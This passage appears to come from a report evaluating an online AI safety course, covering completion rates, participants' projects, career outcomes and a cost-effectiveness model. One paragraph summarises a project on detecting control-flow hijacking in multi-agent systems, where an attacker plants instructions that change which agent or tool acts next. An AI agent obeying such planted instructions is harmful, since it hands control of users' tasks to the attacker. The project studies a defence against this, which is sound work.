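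At the Collab's acceptance rates, 240 admissions would mean 243 to 286 applicants, and at BlueDot's they would mean 600 to 720. The BlueDot range is probably too high, because people who respond to an advertisement are likely to know less about the subject than readers of a specialist newsletter, so BlueDot may have rejected more of them. But accepting anywhere from a third of applicants to nearly all of them would be normal for a course of this kind.

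### How many people finish similar courses

BlueDot's AI Alignment course of June 2024 is the closest comparison. It ran until October, almost the same months as the Center's first run, and also had weekly online discussions followed by a project. Half of its participants submitted a project, compared with 36% in BlueDot's March 2024 course and 17% in its February 2023 course. Jones, who reported these figures, did not define "participants" or say how many there were, so the question about the Center's 240 applies here too.

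Attendance at the eighth session of the taught phase fell slightly, from 71% of participants in March to 67% in June 2024. Jones thought an extra week might have caused the fall. Much of the improvement in projects therefore came from keeping more people after the taught phase ended.

BlueDot's completion rate rose from 17% to 50% in about 16 months, after it made several changes. It kept participants in the same group for the project phase, introduced templates for the proposal and the final write-up, had people set goals and report on them at weekly sessions, and showed them good earlier projects. Jones was uncertain which change had raised the rate, or whether any had. The Center had planned several similar features for its course from the beginning, including weekly check-ins and feedback, so the completion rate of its first run was probably closer to 50% than to 17%. But the difference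 between BlueDot's two figures is a reason not to assume that courses in this field have a typical completion rate, since the same organisation was teaching the same subject both times.

The Collab's completion rates vary even more, from 25% to 63%, depending on the cohort and on whether they are measured against applicants, accepted applicants or attendees. It reported 30 successful completions in winter 2023, which is 48% of the 63 people who attended at least once and 25% of the 118 who applied. For summer 2024 it reported 38 completions, which is 63% of those who attended and 46% of those it had accepted.

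The Collab did not define successful completion, but it evidently did not require people to stay to the last session. Attendance in the winter course fell from about 90% to about 40% by week eight, which is about 25 of 63 people, while 30 completed. The Collab also did not require a project, which was optional and came after the eight taught weeks. Only two people in the summer course submitted one. Under the Center's rule, the Collab's summer completion rate would have been at most 3% instead of 63%.

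The Collab's organisers were unhappy with this and recommended compulsory projects, stricter certificate requirements, and telling applicants more clearly how much time the course would take. For spring 2025 they reported intake figures but left attendance, completion and projects blank because the course was still under way. The completion rates from both organisations therefore date from 2024 or earlier.

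Falling attendance also affects the people who stay. At 40% attendance, a group of six has two or three members left, which is hardly enough for a debate. BlueDot had to break up groups that had become too small and move their members to others, sometimes at a new time, and several participants and facilitators told it this was frustrating. Regrouping would have been just as awkward for the Center, because it had chosen each group's meeting time to suit its members.

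Certificates are also hard to compare. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, BlueDot's governance course awarded its certificate at the end of the taught phase, before the project started, so a participant could skip the project and still count as having completed the course. The Center requires a project, which makes its certificate harder to earn but also gives participants a reason to submit one.

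TARA, an in-person programme, went further by requiring a deposit. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a bond of 150 Australian dollars, which the organisers repaid with an extra 15 dollars to the nineteen people who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and finished a project. This rule is like the Center's, but it specifies the number of sessions. TARA's results would still be a poor guide to the Center's, because people who pay a deposit and travel to a classroom have already shown more commitment than people who fill in an online form.

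Self-paced courses are a poor guide to the facilitated course, because signing up for one takes little commitment. Applying their completion rates to the facilitated course would probably make it look much worse than it was, though those rates may eventually be useful for judging the Center's own Coursera course.

### The same rates applied to 240 people

The table applies the rates from Jones and AIS Collab Germany to the Center's 240 participants, as a worked example.

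| Course | What counts as finishing | Out of whom | Rate | Same rate of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, February 2023 | Submitted a project | Participants | 17% | 41 |
| BlueDot, March 2024 | Submitted a project | Participants | 36% | 86 |
| BlueDot, June 2024 | Submitted a project | Participants | 50% | 120 |
| BlueDot, June 2024 | Attended the eighth session | Participants | 67% | 161 |
| Collab, winter 2023 | "Successful" completion | 118 applicants | 25% | 61 |
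| Collab, winter 2023 | "Successful" completion | 63 who came at least once | 48% | 114 |
| Collab, summer 2024 | "Successful" completion | 82 accepted | 46% | 111 |
| Collab, summer 2024 | "Successful" completion | 60 who came at least once | 63% | 152 |
| Collab, summer 2024 | Submitted an optional project | 60 who came at least once | 3% | 8 |

The results range from 8 to 161 people. The three BlueDot rows for projects are closest to the Center's rule, and they give 41 to 120 certificates for the 2024 run.

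The range of 41 to 120 is not an estimate with a margin of error. Its two ends come from different years of BlueDot's course, and there is no reason to think the Center's rate is more likely to fall between them than outside them. The Center's rule could have pushed its rate above BlueDot's, because participants who handed in nothing lost the certificate, or below it, because they also had to attend the taught phase. The courses also drew different people. BlueDot's covered technical methods for making AI systems do what their developers intend. The Center wrote its material for a non-technical audience and attracted people whose jobs may have had little to do with AI. Such people could be less likely to finish, or more likely if they had given up evenings to learn something unfamiliar.

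The number of certificates is also uncertain because it is unclear whether the Center's figure of 240 counts people admitted or people who took part. If it counts admissions, and 73% of those admitted took part, as at the Collab in summer 2024, there would have been about 176 people in the groups. At a 50% completion rate, 88 of them would have earned a certificate instead of 120.

The published completion rates are also subject to a selection effect. Organisers who measure completion and write about it are probably more attentive than most, and those with a bad result can leave it out. BlueDot published its 17% alongside the later improvement, and the Collab published its two projects, so neither was hiding much. But a course that lost nearly everyone by the fourth week would be unlikely to publish a report, so the range of results across the field is almost certainly wider than the table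 shows.

The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* names eight people from 2025, which gives only a very low minimum for completions that year. If the spring and summer runs had about 253 participants each, eight is less than 2% of them. The list names no one from the 2024 run, so it gives no minimum for how many of the 240 people in that run completed the course.

The Center could settle most of this from its own attendance reports and project submissions. It has published this kind of account for another programme. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a ten-week course the Center ran for undergraduates, using a survey that every graduate had to complete.

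## The projects participants produced

The projects are the most direct evidence of what people who completed the course could do. The Center for AI Safety has named eight projects, each by one author, with five from the spring 2025 run and three from the summer run. It called five of the eight "best projects" and gave the other three honorable mentions.

Three of the projects have write-ups online. Devina Jain scored an AI benchmark for reliability, Nate Sharpe argued against building human-level AI, and Niall Dalton tested how AI models behave in moral dilemmas. No text for the other five has turned up, so only their titles are known.

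### Jain's rubric for benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. In *From Scores to Trust*, Jain (2025) asked how much people should rely on benchmark scores. GPT-4 had scored 86% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that Hendrycks created, and people hailed the result as "college-level AI". Claude 3 then scored 90%, and Jain asked whether the difference was progress or noise.

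Her idea came from an earlier job at Cruise, a self-driving car company, where she had designed a checklist for judging whether simulated miles predicted safety on real roads. She saw the same difficulties in testing language models, where nobody can test every case and artificial tasks have to stand in for real ones. She adapted the checklist through weeks of reading, discussions with her course group and experiments.

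The new checklist, the Benchmark Confidence Rubric, has ten criteria worth up to three points each. Outsiders can score seven of the criteria. Scoring the other three apparently requires an AI company's help, for example to find out whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data. Jain advises marking these as not applicable, so that a benchmark doesn't get a zero for something outsiders cannot check.

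She tried the seven on 300 randomly chosen MMLU questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answering them.

| Criterion | How Jain measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical power | Resampled the answers 1,000 times to see how much the score varied | Interval 7.5 percentage points wide |
| Robustness | Paraphrased the questions, added surface noise and shuffled the wrong answers | Score fell by 2 points at most |
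| Coverage | Calculated how evenly the questions were spread over MMLU's 57 subjects | Very evenly |
| External validity | Compared scientific and technical subjects with the rest | Gap of 4 to 5 points |
| Difficulty | Compared answers to the original questions and the three altered sets | 80% of questions too easy |
| Construct validity | Ran a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, three times to label the questions by subject | Agreement of 0.71 or about 0.8, where 1 is perfect |
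| Transparency | Checked whether the data and scripts were public | Full marks |

Jain concluded that a jump from 87% to 90% "could be pure noise". This is true of 300 questions, but companies normally report scores on the whole benchmark. She puts 300 questions at about 2% of MMLU, so the full set has roughly 15,000. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the interval on the full set would be only about one point wide. A three-point lead on the full set would need another explanation, such as leaked questions or real progress.

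Jain called the test's ability to rank models its weakest point, because GPT-4.1 answered 80% of the questions correctly all four times. But she tested no other model, and one that gets about 87% of questions right, with a score that barely changes when the questions are reworded, will get about 80% right every time. She needed at least one weaker model to find out whether the questions separate good models from bad ones. Her conclusion is probably still right, since the Center had expressed the same doubt about MMLU a few months earlier.

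Two of the other measurements have similar problems. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 4 to 5 points between two halves of a 300-question sample. One small model agreeing with itself about subject labels is poor evidence of construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. According to *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, companies test their models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim broad abilities such as reasoning. A benchmark could get full marks on Jain's seven measurements and still not justify calling a model "college-level AI".

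Jain also suggested that developers use the rubric to drop questions that all models get right or all get wrong, then test each new version on the 300 to 500 most informative ones. This is sensible for comparing models, because questions that all of them answer alike don't help distinguish them. But she also wanted the subset to be large enough for an interval of 2 points or less. At the accuracy she measured, that would take about 4,200 questions, and more if the questions were harder.

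She was candid about most of this, describing the findings as directional signals, the scoring thresholds as starting points and the software as a preliminary version. She also published the code. The project is strong for a few weeks of part-time work, with a clear question and a method others can repeat, although she made some statistical errors that a specialist would have caught.

Jain hoped that the rubric would be an established way of judging benchmarks by 2026. There is no known evidence that a company or leaderboard has adopted it, or that anyone has tested it independently. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) worked on the same problem in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended better probabilistic metrics and more use of measurement theory, the study of how scores relate to what they are supposed to measure. Like Jain,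 they drew on engineering and established theories of risk. Their review supports her choice of problem, but not her particular scores or thresholds.

She dated the post 6 May 2025, three days before the spring run ended, but her references include a paper from 13 May and a website she consulted on 30 May. She must therefore have kept revising it for at least three weeks after the course, so the public version may be better than the one she submitted.

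### Sharpe's case against building AGI

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Nate Sharpe (2025) argued that nobody should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people are far more confident that it would be safe. He counted systems as AGI only if they match the smartest people in essentially every field, act on their own for more than a month, run at least five times faster than a human, and are cheap and easy to copy. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 10 May 2025, the day after the run ended.

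Sharpe first says that companies and states are racing because of competition, money, military advantage and a belief that technical progress is inevitable and good. Each party might privately prefer caution and still race, because none wants to slow down alone. The textbook covers this kind of problem under collective action. Sharpe then argues that well-known optimists assume away the hardest part. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relies on a degree of global cooperation that states have rarely achieved, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom deliberately sets aside the question of control. He describes the dangers using the Center's four categories, from malicious use to rogue AIs.

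The main argument concerns precedent. People often say that AGI is inevitable, and Sharpe answers with five cases in which governments or scientists held back a dangerous technology:

- The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere by the states that joined it.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons of mass destruction in orbit.
- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 banned the development and stockpiling of such weapons.
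- At Asilomar, also in 1975, scientists who had paused some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) drew up safety rules.
- Many countries banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep.

Sharpe admits the comparison is imperfect. Biological weapons and atmospheric tests had little commercial value, and the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground. Satellites that carry nuclear weapons are fairly easy to detect, while the same chips and data can serve both harmless AI and AGI. Three of the four agreements he dates to the 1960s and 1970s also involved the superpowers during a period that may have been unusually good for cooperation.

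The cases therefore support only the modest conclusion that restraint is sometimes possible. They are much weaker evidence that people can restrain a technology that companies expect to be worth trillions of dollars. Asilomar is the closest match to what Sharpe wants, because the scientists paused until they had safety rules and then resumed. But they were a small professional community, and no army or large industry was pressing them to continue.

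Despite the essay's title, Sharpe considers an immediate pause infeasible for now and not quite warranted. He draws on the researcher Carl Shulman's arguments that a pause achieves more when AGI is closer, that a failed early pause would make later calls less credible, and that a pause only some developers observe causes only a short delay. Sharpe objects to the first argument that the closer AGI is, the easier it becomes for one developer to break the pause and finish building it. He therefore proposes that governments and companies agree now on the warning signs that would trigger a worldwide pause.

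Sharpe wants developers to concentrate on defensive technology and on "tool AI", which stays under close human control. He adopts a rule from Anthony Aguirre, another advocate of restraint, that a system may be autonomous, general or intelligent, or perhaps two of these, but never all three. Sharpe considered the language models of the time safer because they were intelligent and general but could not plan and act alone. That example is now badly out of date. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, describe groups of cooperating language models as increasingly autonomous in safety-critical tasks. If developers can add autonomy by connecting existing models, Aguirre's rule becomes much harder to enforce.

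Sharpe also proposes measures at each level of decision-making. He wants talks between the United States and China on access to large computing clusters, national rules on safety evaluations and whistleblowers, and companies willing to stop when a model misses a safety benchmark. He does not explain how to stop enough developers from taking the dangerous path anyway, which he leaves "as an exercise for the reader". He answers the objection that somebody will cheat by saying that arms control has partly worked and that assuming failure guarantees it. He answers the objection about China by saying that AGI nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it first. Both replies depend on rival governments sharing his view of the danger, because a government that expected to control its own AGI would still have a reason to race.

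The essay is more synthesis than original research. During his final review, Sharpe found several older posts that made much the same case. He acknowledged them at the top, linked three at the end, and argued that the idea was still worth repeating because it had not entered the wider debate. An earlier search would have let him start from their arguments. Still, the essay shows that someone who completed the course could combine its ideas with history and current policy, state the main objections and qualify the evidence.

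One reader, who found the essay through an open thread on Astral Codex Ten, asked what people with no job in AI and no influence on policy could usefully do, and whether donations would help. Sharpe had written only a few lines of advice for individuals, mostly about informing themselves and contacting their representatives.

### Dalton's moral simulations

Niall Dalton received an honorable mention for "Evaluating Long-Term Ethical Decision-Making Capabilities of Current Thinking Models in Simulated Scenarios". In *Are Reasoning Models More Moral?*, Dalton asked whether thinking (or reasoning) models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could make consistently sound long-term decisions, in line with human ethical principles, in ambiguous situations where the people involved wanted different things.

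Dalton expected reasoning to make a substantial difference. He thought a model that works through a problem might prefer strategic solutions, as a player in a game would, while one that answers at once might rely on something closer to human reflex. To test this, he wrote several morally ambiguous, multi-stage simulations and ran language models through them.

This is a harder test than a questionnaire, because the results of a model's earlier choices carry forward. It also gives the designer a lot of influence. Dalton had to decide which outcomes counted as ethical in situations he had deliberately made ambiguous, and another designer could reasonably have decided differently.

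The LessWrong post *how does reasoning affect ethical moral task results* reports a separate experiment that tested models three times on 100 questions from each of three sets of moral questions, one of them based on Aesop's fables. Models tended to be less accurate and less confident when they reasoned more. The samples were small, and repeating the test does not make them more representative. Because the experiment measured accuracy on set questions, it neither confirms nor refutes what Dalton's models did in his simulations.

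### The projects known by title

Two of the missing projects are technical. One, Sachit Malik's "AgentGraph: A graph-based approach for detecting control flow hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems", is about attacks on groups of AI agents that pass work to one another. The attacker plants instructions that change which agent or tool acts next. A graph records the agents as points and their messages as links, so software can look for unusual routes.

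Researchers have continued to develop graph-based defences. Pan and colleagues found that existing methods can identify suspicious agents but mostly analyse whole sentences, overlook revealing words and do not explain their results. They developed a method that analyses both sentences and individual words. It targets malicious agents, a problem that overlaps with Malik's. Their criticism would apply to his method only if it also analysed messages as whole sentences, and nothing suggests that they tested his method.

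Marshall Jiang's project is titled "Gauss-Newton Under Adversarial Attacks". The optimisation method used to train a model can affect how easily an attacker later fools it. Gauss-Newton is an optimisation method that uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope, and running it in full takes a lot of computation. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025), which came out the month after the summer run ended, reports that a full version trained language models in 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP, a rival method. Its main findings concern training speed and the use of large batches of data, so they make Gauss-Newton more interesting but don't settle whether it helps against attacks.

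The two policy projects, both from the spring run, were Alexander Golubski's "Trained in China 2030: Prospects for PRC Compute Centralization" and Joseph Chiarenzelli's "Empowering Insiders to Ensure AI Safety". Golubski has a degree in Chinese studies, according to *Alexander Golubski*, a staff page at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He chose a question on which specialists still disagree. China would need to gather scarce advanced chips in a few places to train the largest models.

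One reason for doubt is that central control can go wrong. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of China's science ministry, which took over responsibilities from 15 other state bodies in 2018 and became mired in administration. Beijing began to streamline it in 2023. The same analysis warns against assuming that China must follow the American route to advanced chips. A forecast for 2030 therefore has to consider both how well the state can organise and whether China might take a different technical path.

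Chiarenzelli's subject, insiders at AI companies, is close to one of Sharpe's proposals. Sharpe wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and urged people who work in AI to speak up internally. Employees can see problems that regulators cannot, and may risk their jobs by raising them.

David Rischel's "Do AI systems reason? On the significance of the 'stochastic parrot' debate" is the only philosophical title among the eight. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 to describe the view that language models assemble plausible text without understanding it. Bender defended that view in a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, which the Computer History Museum reported in *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) a few months before the summer run.

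The word "significance" in Rischel's title reflects a real difficulty, because people on the same side of the debate often mean different things. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an online essay, separates the stochastic parrot view into several claims. Some were true of earlier systems but have been refuted by later evidence, some depend on philosophical commitments, and some are impossible to disprove. According to the essay, this leaves a concern about who is accountable for a model's output and an empirical question about how well models generalise.

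### Technical, policy and conceptual work

| Author | Subject | Run in 2025 | Award | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Reliability of benchmarks | Spring | Best project | Technical |
| Chiarenzelli | Insiders and AI safety | Spring | Best project | Policy |
| Golubski | Chinese computing power | Spring | Best project | Policy |
| Sharpe | Not building AGI | Spring | Honorable mention | Policy |
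| Dalton | Ethical decisions in simulations | Spring | Honorable mention | Technical |
| Jiang | Optimisation and adversarial attacks | Summer | Best project | Technical |
| Malik | Hijacking of multi-agent systems | Summer | Best project | Technical |
| Rischel | The "stochastic parrot" debate | Summer | Honorable mention | Conceptual |

Four projects are technical, three concern policy and one is conceptual. Sharpe's essay could also count as conceptual, but about half of it consists of precedents and proposals for governments and companies.

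Half is a high share of technical projects for a course with a non-technical audience. When the Center for AI Safety introduced the first run, it wrote that "researchers, policy-makers and others" would have to make major efforts to manage the risks of AI, a description broad enough to include all the participants. But the textbook does not teach the skills needed to build Jain's test software, so the technical authors must have brought most of those skills with them. Chiarenzelli, Golubski, Sharpe and Rischel worked on subjects much closer to what the course taught.

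The technical projects also differ in difficulty. Jain and Dalton tested finished models from the outside, which takes some programming but no advanced mathematics. Jiang's subject would be hard to approach without a good knowledge of calculus and linear algebra. The course evidently let people with that background work at their own level, although it was not designed to teach them.

### The projects that nobody has listed

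The Center chose the eight projects as the best from two runs of the course, and it has not published the other submissions, their number or its selection criteria. If each run had about 253 participants and between 17% and 50% of them submitted a project, as in BlueDot's courses, there were roughly 86 to 253 projects in all, and the eight would be between 3% and 9% of them. They are good evidence of what the strongest completers could do, but almost no evidence of what an average completer did.

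The selection may also have changed the mix of subjects. Working software and a measured result are often easier to judge than an argument about China, so technical projects may have had an advantage. Alternatively, most submissions may have been technical, and the Center may have made room for policy. Jain won an award for finding fault with a benchmark that the Center's director had created, which suggests that such criticism did not count against a project.

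Other organisers also show only their students' best work. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Projects* lists what it calls the top projects by students who, like the Center's, worked part-time for four weeks. Its six competition winners from the March 2024 alignment course include a study of how language models copy patterns, a test of whether AI can recognise its own bluffs, and a project with seven authors. All six are technical, as was the course. Differences between these six and the Center's eight would reflect the judges' preferences as much as the students' work.

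No project from the 2024 run or the winter 2025–26 run has turned up, on the Center's list or elsewhere. Participants in the 2024 run probably submitted dozens, and some may well be online, but they would be hard to recognise. Jain called the course "AI Safety & Ethics Course", and Sharpe mentioned only a 12-week course on AI safety, so a search for the course's full name would have missed both.

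## What participants went on to do

The Center for AI Safety promised participants in the first run support with their next steps. There appears to be no public survey of what they did next, although the Center may have asked them privately. The Center's phrase "future AI safety leaders" expresses a hope about their careers, and the Center gives no figures for jobs, fellowships or publications alongside it.

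The remaining evidence is the public biographies of a few participants. A biography can show what someone did after the course, but seldom why. It also doesn't show what they would have done without the course, which is needed to tell whether the course changed their career.

### Participants and facilitators with public biographies

Alexander Golubski, who won a "best project" award in spring 2025 for his work on Chinese computing power, probably has the fullest career record. METR has a page on a former staff member with the same name who specializes in Chinese AI policy, so they are very probably the same person. Before METR, he was a Horizon AI Policy Fellow in Washington, where he studied semiconductor export controls, AI's effect on cybersecurity, and Chinese AI policy. Before that, he spent five years building and securing cloud infrastructure.

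METR gives no dates for any of this and does not mention the course, so the order of events is unclear. If Golubski took the course before the fellowship, it may have helped him get in. If he was already a fellow in spring 2025, he was working on Chinese AI policy when he enrolled, so the course cannot have led him to the subject. In either case, his study of Mandarin in Chongqing and his work in cloud computing had prepared him unusually well to write about where China would train its largest models.

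Devina Jain labelled her post on benchmarks as part of her final project, so the course clearly prompted it. But her work on self-driving cars came before the course, and the post cannot show whether she kept working on benchmarks afterwards.

ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, a set of biographies from a research fellowship on AI safety and governance, includes two people who facilitated for the Center, but it is not clear that either had taken the course first. Patrick Fitz led a group in the summer 2025 run while he was an ERA fellow studying China's attempts to build its own machines for printing advanced chips. He already had a master's degree in international affairs from Columbia and had interned at the US State Department and Treasury. Chris Leong had facilitated for both BlueDot and the Center, though his biography does not say which of the Center's courses he taught. He had also helped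 to build AI safety groups in Australia and completed several training programmes.

ERA does not describe either of them as a former participant. The Center found facilitators among people already active in AI policy or safety, and the two biographies are better evidence of that than of what the course did for participants.

None of the 30 ERA fellows mentions having taken the course, while three mention SPAR or ARENA, which are more advanced training programmes. This is only weak evidence that the course rarely led to such fellowships. ERA presumably chose its summer fellows in the spring, when only the 2024 run had finished, and someone with four lines to describe themselves would sooner mention a research programme than an introductory course.

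### What people credit to the course

One reader commented under the Center for AI Safety newsletter's review of 2024 that they were "very grateful" for the course and credited it with a better understanding of the field. The reader did not mention a job, a project or a new contact, and may only have read the textbook, which the Center also calls a course. People who enjoyed a course are also much more likely to thank its organiser in public than people who dropped out.

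A testimonial carries more weight when the person describes something they did and says they would not have done it otherwise. Graduates of ML Safety Scholars, the Center's paid summer programme of 2022, wrote several like this. One was planning a reading group on machine-learning safety at their university and said they would not be doing so without the programme. Another called the programme a challenge that organisers should not make easier, and a third was still unsure whether they were a good fit for technical research. Woodside, who managed the programme, chose the comments that stood out to him, so they show the range of reactions but not how common each one was.

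### The ML Safety Scholars survey

The comments came from a much fuller follow-up than any known for the facilitated course. ML Safety Scholars taught machine learning, deep learning and safety for ten weeks, mostly to undergraduates. More than 450 people applied, and the Center admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The Center published the graduates' names with their final projects, so anyone can look up what they did next.

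Woodside asked every graduate to fill in an anonymous survey, then a second form, under their own name, confirming that they had done so. He paid the final stipend only to those who returned the second form, and all 63 answered. Students could therefore criticise the programme freely and had a strong reason to reply. But nobody can match the answers to names, so the Center could not later check whether a graduate who wrote in 2022 that she was seeking a career in AI safety had found one.

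Forty-four of the 63 respondents said that the programme had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said less important. Nearly half reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the work. According to Woodside, many were trying to work in AI safety and had become more confident in that choice, while some had become less keen on doing the research. He did not consider this a failure, since many students had enrolled to find out whether the work suited them.

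Woodside pointed out that the sample favoured people who had stayed to the end. The 44 graduates who came to think AI safety more important were 70% of those who answered, but only 42% of all 104 students who either graduated or dropped out. If all 41 dropouts had also come to think it more important, the share would have been 82%. The true figure is between 42% and 82%, and probably in the lower half, because 12 of the dropouts said they wanted to spend their time on other things. Women's odds of leaving the programme were more than five times men's, although the sample was small and the estimate imprecise.

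The larger difficulty is that many of the graduates would probably have looked for work in the field anyway. Ninety per cent had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement whose members often treat AI risk as a priority. Two thirds had read a book on AI safety, and 29% had completed a reading group on it. A survey at the end of a programme cannot separate those students from the ones the programme persuaded, and it measures plans when enthusiasm is likely to be highest. Woodside wrote that the real test would come with another survey the following spring.

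These results are weak evidence about the facilitated course, because a student who worked 30 hours a week for ten weeks put in 300 hours, about five times what the facilitated course required, and received a stipend of about $4,500. But the Center could easily use the same method for the facilitated course. It could require a completed survey before issuing a certificate and send the same questions to people who stopped attending. A survey at the application stage would show how many had already decided on a career in the field.

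### The Center's model of student programmes

In July 2023 the Center tried to express the value of student programmes in a single unit, the quality-adjusted research year. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* uses a model built for the Center to compare ML Safety Scholars with other ways of spending money on students. A quality-adjusted research year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make systems withstand inputs designed to fool them.

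For each student, the modellers estimated the expected output over 60 years:

*research years = value of role × ability × total over time of (hours × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still working in AI)*

The value of a role includes the student's chance of reaching it. A professor counts as ten research scientists, while an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a research scientist. The discount makes research done a year from now worth 20% less than research done today, on the grounds that early work in a small field has more influence. The modellers then calculated the same total for a world without the programme. The benefit is the difference between the two totals, multiplied by the number of students.

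The modellers added these factors in stages, and for ML Safety Scholars the estimate changed a great deal along the way.

| Factors included | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and number of students | 64 | 190 |
| Chance and value of a research career | 90 | 270 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 340 | 1,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and the discount | 6.4 | 19 |

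The final estimate for ML Safety Scholars was 6.4 research years for $330,000, or about 19 per million dollars. By the same method, the estimates per million dollars were 140 research years for a student group at a leading university, 340 for small undergraduate research stipends, and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, an expensive programme for secondary-school students. The first row of the table implies about 55 students, so the estimate for ML Safety Scholars works out to roughly six weeks of research per student over a whole career. Before publishing the model, the Center had closed ML Safety Scholars and replaced it with Intro to ML Safety, which it expected to be more cost-effective.

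The estimate depends heavily on what the modellers assumed would happen without the programme. In their teaching example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. With the programme they would work on adversarial robustness, and without it on something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years, and the ten add 11.6.

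If we assume instead that half of the students would have worked on adversarial robustness anyway, the benefit falls to 5.8 research years. If nine in ten would have, it falls to 1.16, a tenth of the original figure. The three estimates differ only in this assumed share.

ML Safety Scholars did poorly in the model because the modellers assumed that it made only a small difference to how relevant the students' later research would be. That assumption fits the fact that 90% of the students already knew something about the subject. The modellers also found that switching between two plausible views of which research topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. The discount rate also strongly affected the totals but seldom changed the ranking of the programmes.

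The modellers drew their inputs from Center staff and surveys of people who run such programmes, and described most of these inputs as first guesses made after "a short moment of thought". A reader asked which of the main inputs came from the Center's own opinions and which from evidence such as feedback surveys. The calculations are public and the ranking of programmes may be roughly right, but the precise figure of 6.4 depends on assumptions that nobody has checked against the students' later careers.

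The Center published the model a year before the facilitated course began. Applying it to the course would also be a problem because it counts only technical research. A participant who used the course to write better AI rules at a ministry would add nothing to the total, although the Center wanted such people to enrol. The course would look far better on cost, since at the 2024 rates facilitators cost at most $125 to $250 per participant in groups of four to eight, against about $6,000 per student in the model of ML Safety Scholars. Leaving aside the Center's own staff pay, which could be considerable, the course would be as good a use of money if it had only a twenty-fourth to a forty-eighth of the effect on each person.

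### Understanding and contacts as the measure of success

An effect that small might never show up as a change of job, and job changes are arguably the wrong measure. The facilitated course took only about 60 hours, and the Center for AI Safety promised understanding and contacts but not a career in AI safety. Job openings in the field also depend on funding and visas, which a discussion group cannot influence.

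Many of the people the Center for AI Safety wanted to reach could be most useful in their current jobs. In an October 2025 message to political scientists, it invited experts to apply their skills to AI safety. A professor of international relations could do this by adding a seminar on AI and arms control to her teaching, but a count of new jobs would leave her out.

Understanding and contacts can also be measured with fairly little effort. ML Safety Scholars had a final exam, and students normally needed about 70% to pass an assignment. The facilitated course would not need anything so strict. The Center could ask applicants a few questions, then repeat them in the last week and again six months later, to find out what participants had learned and how much of it they remembered. To measure contacts, it could ask participants how many members of their group they had spoken to since the course,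 and whether any of those conversations had led to joint work or an introduction to an employer.

Online courses do not automatically produce contacts between participants, so whether this one did needs checking. Woodside reported that several groups of students who had not known one another worked together during the 2022 programme, but that people often kept their cameras off in discussion rooms without a facilitator. He concluded that such sessions need a facilitator. Every group in the facilitated course had one, so it probably did better, though nobody outside the Center can confirm this.

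The Center also made claims about future leaders and experts who apply their skills, which concern what participants do differently after the course as well as what they understand. Participants would not need to have changed jobs to support these claims, but they would have to report some action, such as advising a minister or publishing on the subject, and say whether they would have done it anyway.

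BlueDot has published one measure that falls between attendance and career outcomes, the share of submitted projects rated high quality. Jones reported that this share was 56% in the June 2024 course, up from 42% in March. The share of participants who submitted a project also rose, so about 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project in June, compared with about 15% in March. The ratings depend on the judges, but repeating them lets an organiser see whether a course is improving, which the Center's prizes for a handful of projects cannot do.

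*Field Building Analysis*, an online overview of such programmes, reports that 37% of participants were working full-time in AI safety, citing an analysis of BlueDot's 2022 cohort. This second-hand figure may overstate the share if it covers only people who answered a survey, since those with a new job to report may be more likely to answer. It also includes anyone who already worked in the field before the course. If a fifth of the cohort did, the rise would be 17 percentage points, and that would include people who would have made the move without the course.
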